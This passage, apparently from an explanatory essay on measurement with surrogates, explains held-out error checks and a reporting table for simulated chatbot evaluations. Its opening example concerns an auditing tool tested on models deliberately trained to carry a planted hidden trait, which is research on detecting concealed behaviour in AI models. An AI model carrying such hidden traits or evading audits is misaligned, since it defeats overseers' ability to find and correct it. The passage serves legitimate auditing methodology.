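Without real trials, a team can't measure its surrogate's error. If it has several surrogates, it can at least hold out each one in turn and check how well the others predict it. Suppose an auditing tool is tested on models trained in four different ways to have a planted trait, and finds the trait in 60%, 55%, 50% and 15% of them, respectively. Predicting each rate from the average of the other three gives errors of 20, 13, 7 and 40 points, or 20 on average. Anyone who uses these results to forecast the tool's success on natural traits should expect an error of at least 20 points, unless they can explain why natural traits are easier to predict.

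If the four rates had been between 55% and 60%, the held-out errors would have been tiny. That would show that the tool's success carries over among these four training methods, and support a forecast for a fifth method if the five were exchangeable. It would not show that the tool finds natural traits at a similar rate, because the check can't detect an error that every surrogate shares. The held-out errors would be just as small if the tool found 57% of planted traits and 5% of natural ones.

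The check is more demanding if testers hold out a whole family of surrogates, such as all simulators that share physics code, or hold out the most realistic surrogate they have. Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was a test of the second kind, and a method that had worked on small models brought no clear gain.

*Wrong Together* (2026) examines a related approach for simulated survey respondents, in which people check the estimates that simulators disagree on most. The paper notes that researchers must also check this selection rule against human evidence.

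### What to report

A surrogate result is much easier to judge when it comes with six facts. The example uses the company with 2,000 requests and assumes a correlation of about 0.6 between the real and simulated outcomes. If nobody can measure the target, the number of pairs is zero, and the error should be labelled as an error between surrogates.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Size: the chatbot will succeed with about 64% of real requests |
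| Assumption | Chance chose the 50 paired requests, and the list of 2,000 resembles future requests |
| Number of pairs | 50, all with the current chatbot and simulator |
| Baseline | The 50 real trials alone: 66%, plus or minus 13 points |
| Error | Plus or minus 11 points, at 95% confidence |
| Date last checked | 1 December 2026; repeat after any change to the chatbot, simulator or mix of requests |
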